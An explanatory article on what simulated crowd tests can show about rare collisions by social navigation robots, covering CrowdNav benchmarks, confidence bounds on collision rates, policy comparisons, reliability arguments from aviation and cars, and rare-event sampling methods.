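# What crowd simulation can and cannot show about rare collisions by social navigation robots

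## What does a collision rate from a simulated crowd measure?

Social navigation is the task of moving a robot to a destination through a space that people are also using, such as a hospital corridor or a shopping centre, without hitting anyone or unsettling the people it passes. Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2023) write in *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* that a crisp definition of "social" remains elusive, and they offer eight principles instead, including safety, comfort and politeness. Safety is the easiest of the eight to quantify, because a simulator can count collisions.

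A social navigation policy is the rule that turns what the robot observes into its next movement. Engineers can write this rule by hand, but many now train a neural network by reinforcement learning. The network steers a robot through many attempts, a reward function scores each outcome, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. This takes more practice than a physical robot could get. Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues (2026), in *TASC*, trained a policy for a commercial service robot on roughly 150 days of robot experience, which 10,000 parallel simulations produced in about nine hours. Much of that practice consists of mistakes that nobody would let an untrained robot make among real people. Engineers usually test policies in simulation too, partly for the same reasons and partly because a simulator can replay an identical crowd for every policy being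 compared.

### One episode in CrowdNav

*Crowd-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2018) introduced CrowdNav, a simulator built to train and compare such policies. Researchers still use it as a reference. It represents the robot and the people as discs on a flat plane. At the start of each episode, or simulated trip, the program places the people at random on a circle with a 4-metre radius and gives each of them a goal on the opposite side. It also shifts the starting points and goals slightly at random so that layouts don't repeat. Since everyone is heading across the circle, most paths meet near the middle. The published results for this task are for five people.

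The robot receives the exact position, velocity and radius of every person, but not their goals or preferred speeds. At each time step, the policy selects one of 80 moves (five speeds in each of sixteen directions) by estimating the value of the situation each would lead to. The robot reaches the chosen velocity instantly and can travel in any direction, which few real robots can do.

The reward for a step depends on d, the smallest gap between the robot's edge and the nearest person's edge during that step:

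- if d is below zero, so that the discs overlap, the reward is −0.25;
- if d is between zero and 0.2 metres, the reward is −0.1 + d/2, a penalty that shrinks to nothing as the gap widens to 20 centimetres;
- if the robot reaches its goal, the reward is 1;
- in all other cases the reward is 0.

The penalty for a collision is therefore a quarter the size of the reward for arriving. The total loss is larger, because a collision also ends the episode and the robot misses the reward for arriving.

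An episode can end in arrival, a collision with a person, or a timeout. In *Learning Crowd Behaviors in Navigation with Attention-based Spatial-Temporal Graphs*, Zhou and Garcke (2024) rebuilt the same 4-metre circle and set the time limit at 25 seconds. The collision rate is the share of test episodes that end in a collision as the benchmark defines it. CrowdNav counts any overlap between the robot's disc and a person's. A light brush and a full-speed impact therefore count the same, and the rate does not show who moved into whom.

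A low collision rate also means little without the timeout rate. *IR-SIM* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight controllers in a small arena full of robots. With ten robots, a planner called RDA had no collisions in 100 episodes, but it also had no successes because every episode timed out.

### How the simulated pedestrians move

The simulated people in CrowdNav follow a rule called optimal reciprocal collision avoidance, or ORCA. For each neighbour, an ORCA agent works out which velocities would soon lead to a collision, then finds the smallest change of velocity that would prevent it. The agent makes half of that change and leaves the other half to the neighbour. Two ORCA walkers who meet head-on each shift a little to the side and pass. If only one of them follows the rule, the correction is too small. Malmir and colleagues note that real pedestrians do not reliably make their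 half of the change. Chen and colleagues varied the crowd by drawing each simulated person's ORCA parameters from a Gaussian distribution.

The main alternative comes from an older paper, *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics* (Helbing and Molnár, 1995), which treats a walker as a particle under several forces. These represent the person's motivation to speed up, slow down or turn, rather than physical forces. One force pulls the walker back towards a desired velocity. It equals the difference between the desired and actual velocity, divided by a relaxation time, which the paper sets to half a second. Other forces push the walker away from people and walls and weaken exponentially with distance. The model can also include attractions, for example to a friend or a shop window, and a random term for irregular behaviour.

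Helbing and Molnár's model, with desired speeds averaging 1.34 metres per second, reproduced patterns seen in real crowds. Walkers going the same way formed lanes, and two groups at a narrow door took turns passing through. These are patterns of whole crowds in ordinary conditions. Helbing and Molnár limited the model to standard situations, in which walkers react almost by reflex, and left new or complex situations to other kinds of model.

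Besides choosing a rule to move the pedestrians, the experimenter must decide whether they react to the robot. The simulated people avoid one another in either case, but they avoid the robot only if it is set to be visible to them. Chen and colleagues tested both settings. They regarded the invisible setting as a clean test of whether a policy can anticipate a crowd that it does not influence, and the visible one as closer to reality.

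Another reason to make the robot invisible during training is that a visible robot can collect high rewards by driving straight at people if everyone gives way. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Intention Aware Robot Crowd Navigation with Attention-Based Interaction Graph*, chose the invisible setting to keep their policy from learning this. In *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026), the robot is invisible in training, so that it learns to take full responsibility for avoiding people, but visible in testing, for realism. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) does the same and calls the invisible setting "ghost mode".

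If simulated pedestrians cannot see the robot, the collision rate measures how well the robot's policy avoids people who never move out of its way, whereas if they can see it, the rate measures the joint performance of the policy and the pedestrian model. Malmir and colleagues used an intermediate setting. Their social-force pedestrians steer around the robot only when it is within 2 metres and inside a 200-degree arc in front of them, and never slow down for it. With ten pedestrians, 17.4% of episodes ended in a pedestrian collision. In 78% of those collisions, the pedestrian was approaching faster than the robot was. The researchers concluded that the rate depends on both the policy and how weakly their simulated people yield.

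### The 2018 results

Chen and colleagues ran 500 random test cases in each setting and compared five policies. One was ORCA, this time steering the robot. CADRL is a learned policy that considers one pedestrian at a time and acts on the worst case. LSTM-RL feeds information about each pedestrian in turn into a network with memory. The researchers' own policy, SARL, learns how much weight to give each person, and LM-SARL adds a small map of the neighbours around each person.

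| Policy | Success, invisible robot | Collision, invisible robot | Success, visible robot | Collision, visible robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 43% | 57% | 99% | 0% |
| CADRL | 78% | 22% | 94% | 3% |
| LSTM-RL | 95% | 3% | 98% | 2% |
| SARL | 100% | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| LM-SARL | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

ORCA's collapse from 99% success to 43% shows how much depends on the pedestrians. When they hold up their half of the bargain, the rule has no collisions by design. When they do not see the robot, it hits someone in more than half of all trips. (The comparison is not perfectly clean, because in the visible setting Chen and colleagues also gave the ORCA robot an extra 10 centimetres of clearance.)

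The published collision rates are fractions rounded to two decimal places, so 1% could mean three to seven collisions in 500 episodes, and 0% could mean up to two. For SARL with an invisible robot, the zero is exact because the policy completed every test case. Even so, no collisions in 500 episodes is compatible with a true collision probability of up to about 0.6%. SARL took 10.55 seconds on average to reach its goal, so the 500 trips add up to less than an hour and a half of simulated motion.

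These figures are out of date. Tests with five people on a circle no longer distinguish good policies from very good ones, and larger crowds are much harder. Malmir and colleagues list published collision rates for MODSRL, a policy from 2024, of 0.2% with five people, 3.4% with ten and 7.8% with fifteen.

### CrowdNav++

Liu and colleagues built a denser test. Both the test and the policy they trained in it are now known as CrowdNav++. The test places up to 20 people in a 12-by-12-metre square. The robot and the people start at random positions with random goals, and anyone who reaches a goal immediately gets a new one, so the crowd never thins out. People vary in size and have top speeds from 0.5 to 1.5 metres per second. They use ORCA to avoid each other but ignore the robot.

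*Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (Li and Garcke, 2026) describes a simulation in which each person switches to a new goal with a probability of one half every second. An episode lasts at most 50 seconds. The workspace has no walls, so a robot can leave it and go round the crowd. Each policy is tested on 500 seeds, which are numbers that fix all the random draws of an episode. None of these seeds is used in training.

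Failures are common in CrowdNav++. Liu and colleagues' best policy without access to people's true future paths succeeded in 89% of the 500 test cases, compared with 69% for ORCA. Four years later, Li and Garcke reached 90.6%. Neither paper gives a separate collision rate, so readers cannot tell from the tables how many failures were collisions rather than timeouts.

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, do separate them. They ran 1,250 test episodes with the same kind of crowd, 20 people in a 12-metre square, in an environment they call CrowdNav. The CrowdNav++ policy collided in 13.81% of episodes and ORCA in 27.52%. Their own policy, which keeps farther from people whose movements it has predicted badly, collided in 2.93%.

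### From a rate to a probability

Each of these percentages estimates an underlying collision probability that nobody observes directly. A simulator draws its episodes from a test distribution, the probability distribution over layouts, crowds and pedestrian behaviour that its designers wrote into it. For a given policy and test distribution, a randomly drawn episode has a fixed probability p of ending in a collision. Monte Carlo testing estimates p by running n independent episodes, counting the k that end in a collision, and computing the rate k/n.

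Therefore, p depends on the test distribution as well as the policy. When Yao and colleagues replaced the ORCA pedestrians with social-force pedestrians without changing the trained policies, the collision rate of the CrowdNav++ policy fell from 13.81% to 7.52%. Both numbers are sound estimates, each for its own test distribution.

The unit also matters, because p in these benchmarks is a probability per trip and the trips are short. A robot with a p of one in a thousand would probably have no collisions in 500 episodes, so it would look excellent in any of the tables above. If it made 200 such trips a day among people, it would hit someone about every five days.

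A hospital or regulator would want a policy to be certified, which takes more than an estimate. Certifying a policy means showing, at a stated confidence and for a stated domain of use, that its collision probability is below a stated limit. The limit might be one collision in 10,000 trips, and the domain might be the ground-floor corridors of one hospital during visiting hours. A confidence of 95% would mean that a robot over the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. Without a stated domain, the claim is not definite, because the collision probability changes with the crowd. Malmir and colleagues do not present their simulated rates as a certificate, and they want an explicit bound on the collision rate before they test their robot with real people.

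Two sources of error keep a benchmark result from serving as a certificate. First, the observed collision rate can differ from the simulator's true p because of sampling error, which running more episodes reduces. Second, the simulator's p can differ from the probability of a collision in the place where the robot will work, and running more episodes in the same simulator does not reduce that difference. The survey *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025) attributes real-world failures to human behaviour that the simulation did not model, noisy perception, and people hidden from the robot's sensors. Liu and colleagues describe the simulated people in their own benchmark as "far from realistic". They also tested their policy on a small wheeled robot in a room with one to four people, and 15 of 18 trials succeeded. In the three failures, the robot turned too widely and hit a wall,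 which could not have happened in the simulator because it had no walls.

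## How rare a collision can a given number of episodes rule out?

Readers can calculate the sampling error in a collision rate from the number of episodes run and the number that ended in a collision. The calculation is simplest when there were no collisions.

### The rule of three

Suppose each episode ends in a collision with probability p, whatever happened in the others. One episode then has a probability of 1 − p of ending without a collision, and n episodes in a row have a probability of (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

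(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

SARL had no collisions in 500 episodes, which gives an upper bound of 3/500, or 0.6%. At 200 trips a day, a rate of 0.6% would mean 1.2 collisions a day on average. The policy's true p may be far lower, even zero, but 500 episodes are not enough to tell.

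The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) bound extends the same reasoning to tests with some collisions. It is the value of p at which the chance of k or fewer collisions in n episodes is 5%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, recommends exact intervals, or the similar Wilson interval, for rates near 0 or 1. The more familiar standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable for such rates. For example, it is zero after 500 episodes without a collision, even though the true collision rate is still uncertain.

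For a test of 500 episodes, the exact bounds are as follows.

| Collisions in 500 episodes | Rate to two decimals | 95% upper bound on p | Collisions per day at that bound (200 trips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.6% | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.9% | 1.9 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 1.3% | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.5% | 3.1 |
| 7 | 0.01 | 2.6% | 5.2 |

If a 0.00 in the CrowdNav results was rounded down from two collisions, the bound is about 1.3%, double the bound for zero collisions. ORCA's 0% with a visible robot could be such a case, since its success rate was 99%. Authors could remove the ambiguity by reporting the number of collisions.

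Tests with physical robots are much smaller. *RESONATE* (2026) describes 320 real runs of social navigation planners, five for each planner in each scenario. If a planner completes five runs without a collision, the 95% upper bound on its collision rate per run in that scenario is 45%.

### Estimating a probability instead of ruling one out

To estimate p rather than only bound it from above, a tester has to observe collisions. The number of collisions in n episodes has variance np(1 − p), so the observed collision rate has standard error √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative error, √((1 − p)/(np)), which is about 1/√(np) for small p.

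In n episodes, each with collision probability p, the expected number of collisions is np. Running more episodes makes the estimate of p more precise only by producing more collisions. A relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 collisions, or about 100/p episodes. The 95% interval still extends about 20% to either side of the estimate.

The table gives both requirements and the simulated time each would take at 10.5 seconds per episode, roughly the average trip time of the SARL policy in CrowdNav.

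| True or limiting p | Clean episodes needed to rule p out (3/p) | Simulated time | Episodes needed to estimate p within 10% (100/p) | Simulated time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 53 minutes | 10,000 | 29 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 88 hours | 1 million | 2,900 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 8,750 hours | 100 million | 33 years |

The usual 500 episodes can rule out a collision probability of 1 in 100, but not one much lower. Newer benchmarks use a similar number. *SONG* (2026), a photorealistic simulation platform for social navigation, has 500 test episodes, including 100 classed as hard. A policy with no collisions in those 100 could still have a 3% collision probability in hard episodes.

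Malmir and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes at each of three crowd sizes. With ten pedestrians, the collision rate was 17.4%, or about 1,740 collisions, which gives a relative standard error of about 2%. If p were 1 in 10,000, the same number of episodes would produce about one collision, too few to estimate p with any precision.

The figures for ruling p out are minimums, because they require a test with no collisions. Many acceptable policies would fail such a test by bad luck. A policy whose true collision probability is a third of p has only a 37% chance of completing 3/p episodes without a collision, and a policy at a tenth of p has a 74% chance. A tester can allow one collision and keep 95% confidence by running 4.74/p episodes instead. The policy at a tenth of p then passes 92% of the time. When p is 1 in 10,000, allowing one collision raises the number of episodes required from 30,000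 to about 47,000.

### Comparing two policies

Most papers on crowd navigation use collision rates to argue that a new policy is better than an old one. Two estimates are now uncertain instead of one, and the difference between them is smaller than either. To plan such a comparison, a researcher chooses a significance level, which is the chance of announcing a difference when there is none, and a power, which is the chance of detecting a difference that exists. With the common choices of 5% and 80%, the number of episodes needed for each policy is approximately

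n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For collision probabilities of 1% and 0.5%, this gives about 4,700 episodes per policy. Distinguishing 2% from 1% takes about 2,300. Halving both probabilities roughly doubles the number of episodes, so comparisons need more episodes as policies improve. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes a test of the CrowdNav++ type as "close to saturation" for learned policies. The remaining differences between policies on that test are small.

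Suppose a paper reports collision rates of 2% for an old policy and 1% for a new one, each from 500 episodes. That is 10 collisions against 5. If the policies were equally safe, each of the 15 collisions would be equally likely to have come from either, and a split at least as uneven as 10 to 5 would occur about 30% of the time. The evidence of a difference is therefore too weak to act on, even if the paper reports that the new policy halves collisions. With 15 collisions in total, the split would have to be at least 12 to 3 to be significant at the 5% level.

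*MOVER* (2026), a paper on planning for self-driving cars, applies this kind of test to its own results. Its planner had 18 collisions in 15,357 checks, and a baseline had 29 in the same number. That is 38% fewer, but two equally safe planners would show a gap at least that large 14% of the time (p = 0.14). *MOVER* calls the difference directional and not statistically resolved.

Few papers on crowd navigation are this careful. Li and Garcke compare their policy's 90.6% success rate with the 87.0% that Liu and colleagues published for a version of CrowdNav++ that predicts people will keep walking at constant velocity. In 500 episodes each, that is 453 successes against 435, and an ordinary two-sample test gives a p-value of about 0.07. The same test against Liu and colleagues' best realistic policy, which had an 89% success rate, gives a p-value of about 0.4, so most of the apparent progress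 on this benchmark over four years could be sampling noise.

Running both policies on the same seeds can reduce the number of episodes needed to compare them. McNemar's test, the standard method for such pairs, uses only the episodes in which one policy collides and the other does not. If the better policy collides only in episodes where the worse one also collides, about 1,600 pairs are enough to distinguish a 1% collision rate from 0.5%. If the two never collide in the same episode, the number rises back to about 4,700. Pairing probably helps most with an invisible robot, because the simulated people then walk the same paths whichever policy is driving. The test requires the outcome of each episode, so a reader can't apply it to a published table.

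Recent guidance on evaluating robots contains similar calculations, mostly for robot arms. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, asked researchers to report their experimental conditions, test their results statistically and describe how their robots fail. *PhAIL* (2026), a benchmark with physical robots, reports that studies in the field typically run 10 to 20 trials, and calculates that detecting a difference of five percentage points takes 600 to 1,500 paired trials. The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) repeats another paper's warning of a "significant risk that many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise".

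*RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, recommends at least 100 episodes per task for differences smaller than 10%. That advice is sensible for success rates between 50% and 90%, but it needs adjusting for collisions. With a collision probability of 1% per episode, 100 episodes would produce one collision on average and often none.

### What breaks the formulas

All of these calculations assume a fixed policy, a number of episodes chosen in advance, and independent draws from the test distribution. Ordinary research practice violates these assumptions in several ways, so the reported rate is usually too low or stated with too much certainty.

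If a researcher runs 500 episodes, finds no significant difference, then runs 500 more and repeats a standard test, the false positive rate rises above the stated level. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) showed this effect in simulations. The paper proposes a method called STEP, which fixes only a maximum number of trials and spreads the permitted 5% of false positives over the whole sequence. The researcher can then check after every trial and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. In a simulated block-stacking task, one policy never succeeded in 500 trials and the other succeeded in 3% of them. STEP detected the difference after 225 trials per policy, while two older sequential methods needed 329 and 417. None of the methods reached a decision when the success rates were 59% and 68% in 100 real trials per policy.

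Choosing the best version of a policy on the test seeds does more damage. Training produces checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at different stages. If 20 checkpoints all had a true collision probability of 1%, each would average five collisions in 500 episodes, but the counts would vary by chance. If the counts were independent, there would be a 56% chance that at least one checkpoint had no more than one collision. A researcher who published that checkpoint's result would report a collision rate of 0.2% or less for a policy with a true rate of 1%. In practice, checkpoints from one training run tend to fail in the same episodes, so the effect is smaller.

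A tester can correct for the selection. To allow at most a 5% chance that any of m unsafe checkpoints has a clean run, each one's chance must be below 0.05/m, which raises the bound after n clean episodes to ln(m/0.05)/n. With 20 checkpoints and 500 episodes, the bound is 1.2% instead of 0.6%. It is simpler to choose the checkpoint using episodes that are not part of the test. Li and Garcke, who warn that crowd benchmarks are "sensitive to random seeds", use separate seeds for training, validation and the final test. Malmir and colleagues evaluated the checkpoint nearest the peak training success rate, so the test episodes did not affect the choice.

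Published test seeds cause the same problem across a whole field. If many groups test on the same 500 crowds, and journals prefer the policies that do well, the published policies will tend to suit those 500 crowds, even if nobody cheats. By the formula above, choosing among 1,000 candidates raises the bound for a clean run to 2%. Even that is optimistic if the designers adjusted their methods to prevent earlier failures on the same seeds. Old seeds are useful for comparing a new policy with published ones, but an estimate of p should come from new seeds, which a simulator can generate with almost no effort.

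The same code also produces a different policy each time it is trained, because each run starts from different random weights and meets different crowds. More test episodes narrow the uncertainty about one trained policy, but not about the method that produced it. To test the value of a time-to-collision signal, Malmir and colleagues trained four policies with it and four without. With ten pedestrians, the mean collision rate was 18.4% with the signal and 24.2% without. At every crowd size, every policy with the signal collided less than every policy without it. There are 70 ways to divide eight policies into two groups of four, and only two put the four lowest collision rates in one group, so the p-value is 2/70, or 0.029. With four runs per group, this test can't give a smaller p-value, however many episodes each policy completes.

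Six of the eight retrained policies also stood still when there were no pedestrians, a defect the original policy lacked. The evidence for a certificate therefore applies only to the frozen network that was tested. If the manufacturer retrains it, even with identical code, the count of clean episodes has to restart from zero.

The assumption that episodes are independent can also fail. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of industrial tasks, has robots do one job after another without a reset, so each job starts in the state the previous ones left. Treating the jobs as independent would make the results look more certain than they are, and the paper recommends using whole runs as the unit of analysis. Crowd simulators mostly avoid this problem by resetting before every episode.

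Running thousands of episodes in parallel can bias the measured collision rate upward. A collision ends an episode early, and the simulator immediately starts another in its place. If the tester counts every episode that finishes within, say, one minute, short episodes are overrepresented and the collision rate comes out too high. Malmir and colleagues avoided this bias by counting only the first episode in each of their 10,000 parallel environments and running every one of those episodes to its end.

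### Older arguments from aircraft and cars

The same arithmetic applies to critical systems in civil aircraft, where the limits are far stricter. A common requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991, expanded into a journal article in 1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that a tester would expect to wait more than a million years for a single failure with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

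Engineers sometimes try to avoid this problem by combining parts. If three programs vote on every output and each fails once in a million executions, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion, if their failures are independent. Butler and Finelli replied that independence is a claim about extremely rare events, so checking it takes as much testing as checking the whole system. The same objection applies to a robot with a learned policy and a separate emergency stop. If each fails once in 1,000 encounters, the pair fails once in a million only if they have no weakness in common, and a person stepping out from behind a door might make both fail.

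Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, calculated how likely a system is to keep working after a long period without failures. They assumed a constant but unknown failure rate and an observer with no prior opinion about it. If the system has run for t₀ hours without a failure, the probability that it will run for another t hours without one is t₀/(t₀ + t), so a system that has worked for 1,000 hours has an even chance of working for 1,000 more. By the same reasoning, a policy that has completed 500 episodes without a collision has an even chance of completing 500 more, which would take a robot making 200 trips a day two and a half days.

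An observer who already has good reasons to trust the system can believe more than this. But Littlewood and Strigini showed that the observer's confidence then comes almost entirely from that prior trust. Someone who tests for 1,000 hours and concludes that the median time to failure is a million hours must have more or less believed it at the start.

Repairing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns. In data from a command-and-control system, total testing time was 22 times the current mean time to failure after 40 faults, and 70 times after 130. Frequent faults are found and fixed first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the system less. A repair can also introduce a new fault.

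Kalra and Paddock applied the argument to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (RAND Corporation, 2016). American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death, which is the rule of three with miles in place of episodes. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, and showing a 20% improvement on human drivers would take 11 billion. More common events take fewer miles to bound. Human drivers have 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so 1.6 million miles without one would be enough to show that a self-driving car is no worse on that measure.

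On a mailing list for safety engineers in December 2025, Derek Jones criticized the small fleet in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, pointing out that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a reply on the same thread, Strigini (2025) answered that this changes the question, because Kalra and Paddock asked what a developer can show before regulators allow large numbers of cars onto the roads, and a fleet of 100,000 would mean they already had. He conceded that the calculation assumes the car and its use stay the same throughout, which is normally untrue. He still considers it useful as a best case, because any claim that fails under that assumption will also fail in practice.

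### Why simulation changes the arithmetic

These pessimistic results are about hours of real operation, but a crowd simulator doesn't have to run in real time. The limits for a small indoor robot are also much looser. One collision in a million 10.5-second trips is one in about 2,900 hours of driving, more than 300,000 times the rate allowed for aircraft systems.

Ruling out a collision probability of 1 in a million takes 3 million episodes without a collision, or 8,750 simulated hours. Malmir and colleagues' training run simulated about 400 hours per real hour on a single graphics processor, with a detailed three-dimensional model of the robot. At that speed, 3 million episodes would take less than a day. Estimating such a probability to within 10% requires 100 million episodes, which would take about a month on one processor or three days on ten. Most papers use 500 episodes by convention,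 and a laboratory with a fast simulator has no good reason to stop there. With a slower simulator, importance sampling may reduce the number of episodes needed by drawing dangerous episodes more often than they would occur and correcting for it.

Littlewood and Strigini accepted this point when they returned to their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They wrote that fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test software is correct and whether the test oracle, which decides if a run has passed, can be trusted.

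Both doubts become more serious as p shrinks. In about 0.1% of Malmir and colleagues' episodes, two conditions for ending the episode were met in the same step, so some episodes counted as two outcomes. Double counting on that scale barely affects a rate of 17.4%, but it is ten times as large as a rate of 1 in 10,000. A simulator that checked for overlaps only at the end of each quarter-second step could also miss a brief contact, because a robot and a fast walker approaching each other at a combined 2.5 metres per second close more than 60 centimetres in that time.

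Even with perfect software, the bound would apply only to p for that policy in that simulator. In Yao and colleagues' tests, switching from ORCA to social-force pedestrians changed the CrowdNav++ policy's collision rate by 6.3 percentage points. The original rate, measured over 1,250 episodes, had a standard error of about one point. Another ten million episodes would have reduced that error to almost zero but would not have removed the 6.3-point difference in collision rate.

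## Can rare collisions be sampled faster?

When a policy collides only once in 100,000 trips, plain Monte Carlo testing uses nearly all its computing time on trips without a collision. Engineers who work on aircraft, structures and self-driving cars have developed methods that steer a simulation towards failures. Some only find failures for engineers to study and fix, while others estimate the probability of failure, which a certificate requires.

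### Finding a collision

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way in which a system can fail. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, set it up as a reinforcement learning problem. The learner, usually called the adversary, controls the surroundings rather than the system under test. One round of the search has four steps:

1. The simulator starts from a chosen situation.
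2. At each time step, the adversary chooses a disturbance, such as a change in a pedestrian's walking or an error in a sensor reading.
3. The system under test reacts. The simulator then returns the probability of the disturbance and whether a collision has occurred.
4. The adversary receives a reward, and the learning algorithm adjusts its choices before the next round.

The adversary's reward favors likely failures over bizarre ones. A collision gives a reward of zero, the highest possible. Each step before it receives a penalty that grows as the disturbance becomes less probable, and a run that reaches the time limit without a collision receives a very large penalty. If each step's penalty is the negative logarithm of the disturbance's probability, the penalties add up to the negative logarithm of the whole sequence's probability. The adversary therefore maximizes its reward by finding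 the most probable sequence that ends in a collision.

In an example from driving research, a car approaches a pedestrian crossing at 11.2 metres per second from 35 metres away. A pedestrian starts 2 metres away and walks at 1 metre per second. The adversary controls the pedestrian's movements and the noise in the car's sensors, and receives a larger penalty for disturbances far from the average. If the run ends without a collision, it receives a penalty of 100,000 plus 10,000 times the final distance between the car and the pedestrian. The distance term speeds up the early search, before the adversary has caused any collisions, because near misses receive smaller penalties than wide ones.

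The adversary can search for collisions by choosing only the seeds of the simulator's random number generators, without directly controlling the people. In tests of aircraft collision-avoidance software, this method found pilot responses that brought two aircraft within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. Crowd simulators already run from seeds, so a tester could attack a navigation policy in the same way.

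Such a search returns one sequence of events and its likelihood. Koren and colleagues point out that no other failure is more likely. This limits the probability of each failure separately, but the collision probability is the sum over all failures, of which there may be an enormous number. Suppose that each of 20 pedestrians decides once a second, with even odds, whether to change direction. A 50-second episode contains 1,000 decisions, so any exact sequence of them has a probability of 1 in 2^1000, whether the robot collides in half of all episodes or in one in a million. The search can also get stuck on a failure that is only the most likely of its kind, and a search that finds no collision does not prove that there are none.

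### Importance sampling

To estimate a probability from a sample with extra dangerous episodes, importance sampling gives each episode a weight. Let x stand for all the random quantities in an episode, f(x) for their probability density under the test distribution, and q(x) for the density from which the tester actually draws. The importance sampling estimate from n episodes is

p̂ = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) × c(xᵢ), with w(x) = f(x)/q(x)

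where c is 1 if the episode ends in a collision and 0 if it does not. An episode that the tester has made 1,000 times more common counts for a thousandth of a collision. The estimate is correct on average for any q that can produce every collision that f can produce, but its precision depends heavily on the choice.

*Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (Renganathan and Booth, 2026) gives a short proof that there is a perfect choice of the sampling distribution q. If q produces only collisions, in proportion to their natural probabilities, every weight equals the collision probability p, and a single run gives the exact answer. Building this q requires already knowing p, so practical methods approximate it.

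Suppose one random number, such as how sharply a pedestrian swerves, decides the outcome of each trip. The number follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and the robot collides when the number exceeds 4. The collision probability is then about 3.2 in 100,000, and estimating it by plain sampling with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 3.2 million runs.

If the tester draws x from a normal distribution centred on 4 instead of 0, half of the runs end in a collision. Each collision is weighted by e^(8 − 4x), so one at x = 4 counts as about 1/3,000 and one at x = 5 as about 1/163,000. The variance of a single weighted outcome is about 4.5 times p², compared with about 32,000 times p² for plain sampling. A relative error of 10% therefore takes 4.5/0.1², or about 450 runs, about 7,000 times fewer than with plain sampling.

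### Finding where to sample

The example is easy because the tester knows in advance that collisions happen above 4. In a crowd simulator, nobody knows which combinations of starting points, goals and speeds are dangerous. Two widely used methods find them by starting with less serious events and moving step by step toward collisions. Both need a score for how close each run came to failure, which for a robot could be its smallest distance from any person during the run.

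The cross-entropy method adjusts the sampling distribution in stages. The tester chooses a family of distributions, draws a batch of runs, and fits a new member of the family to the most dangerous tenth, weighted as above. The tester then draws the next batch from the fitted distribution. In the example, with the spread fixed at 1, the most dangerous tenth of the first batch lies above 1.28 and has a mean of about 1.8. Sampling around 1.8 moves the centre to about 3.3, and sampling around 3.3 moves it to about 4.2. A final batch drawn around 4.2 gives an estimate about as efficient as the one centred on 4. The method is named after its measure of fit, the cross-entropy between the fitted distribution and the perfect one.

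Subset simulation breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones and multiplies their conditional probabilities. For example, suppose a tester wants the probability that a standard normal number exceeds 4. Of all such numbers, 10% exceed 1.28, and 10% of those exceed 2.33. Two more 10% steps reach 3.09 and 3.72, and 32% of the numbers above 3.72 exceed 4. The product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.32, or 3.2 in 100,000, and the tester never has to estimate a probability below 10%.

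After each batch of runs, the tester sets the next threshold at the score that the most dangerous tenth of them passed. The tester then makes small random changes to those runs to produce the next batch, rejecting any change that takes a run back across the threshold. If the runs at each level were independent, about 19,000 in total would give a relative error of 10%. But each run resembles the one it was made from, so the method needs more.

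### Missed failure modes

Suppose the robot in the example also collides when the random number is below −4, perhaps because it handles a swerve to the left as badly as one to the right. The true collision probability doubles to 6.3 in 100,000. A tester who samples around 4 would need more than a quadrillion runs, on average, to see one value below −4. After 450 runs, the estimate is still about 3.2 in 100,000, half the true value, with a misleadingly narrow 95% interval of about 2.5 to 3.8 in 100,000.

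The estimator is still unbiased, but that doesn't help in practice. If a run did land below −4, its weight would be at least 26 billion and the estimated probability would jump to more than 50 million. The average over all possible tests is correct only because it includes these absurd estimates, which nobody will ever see.

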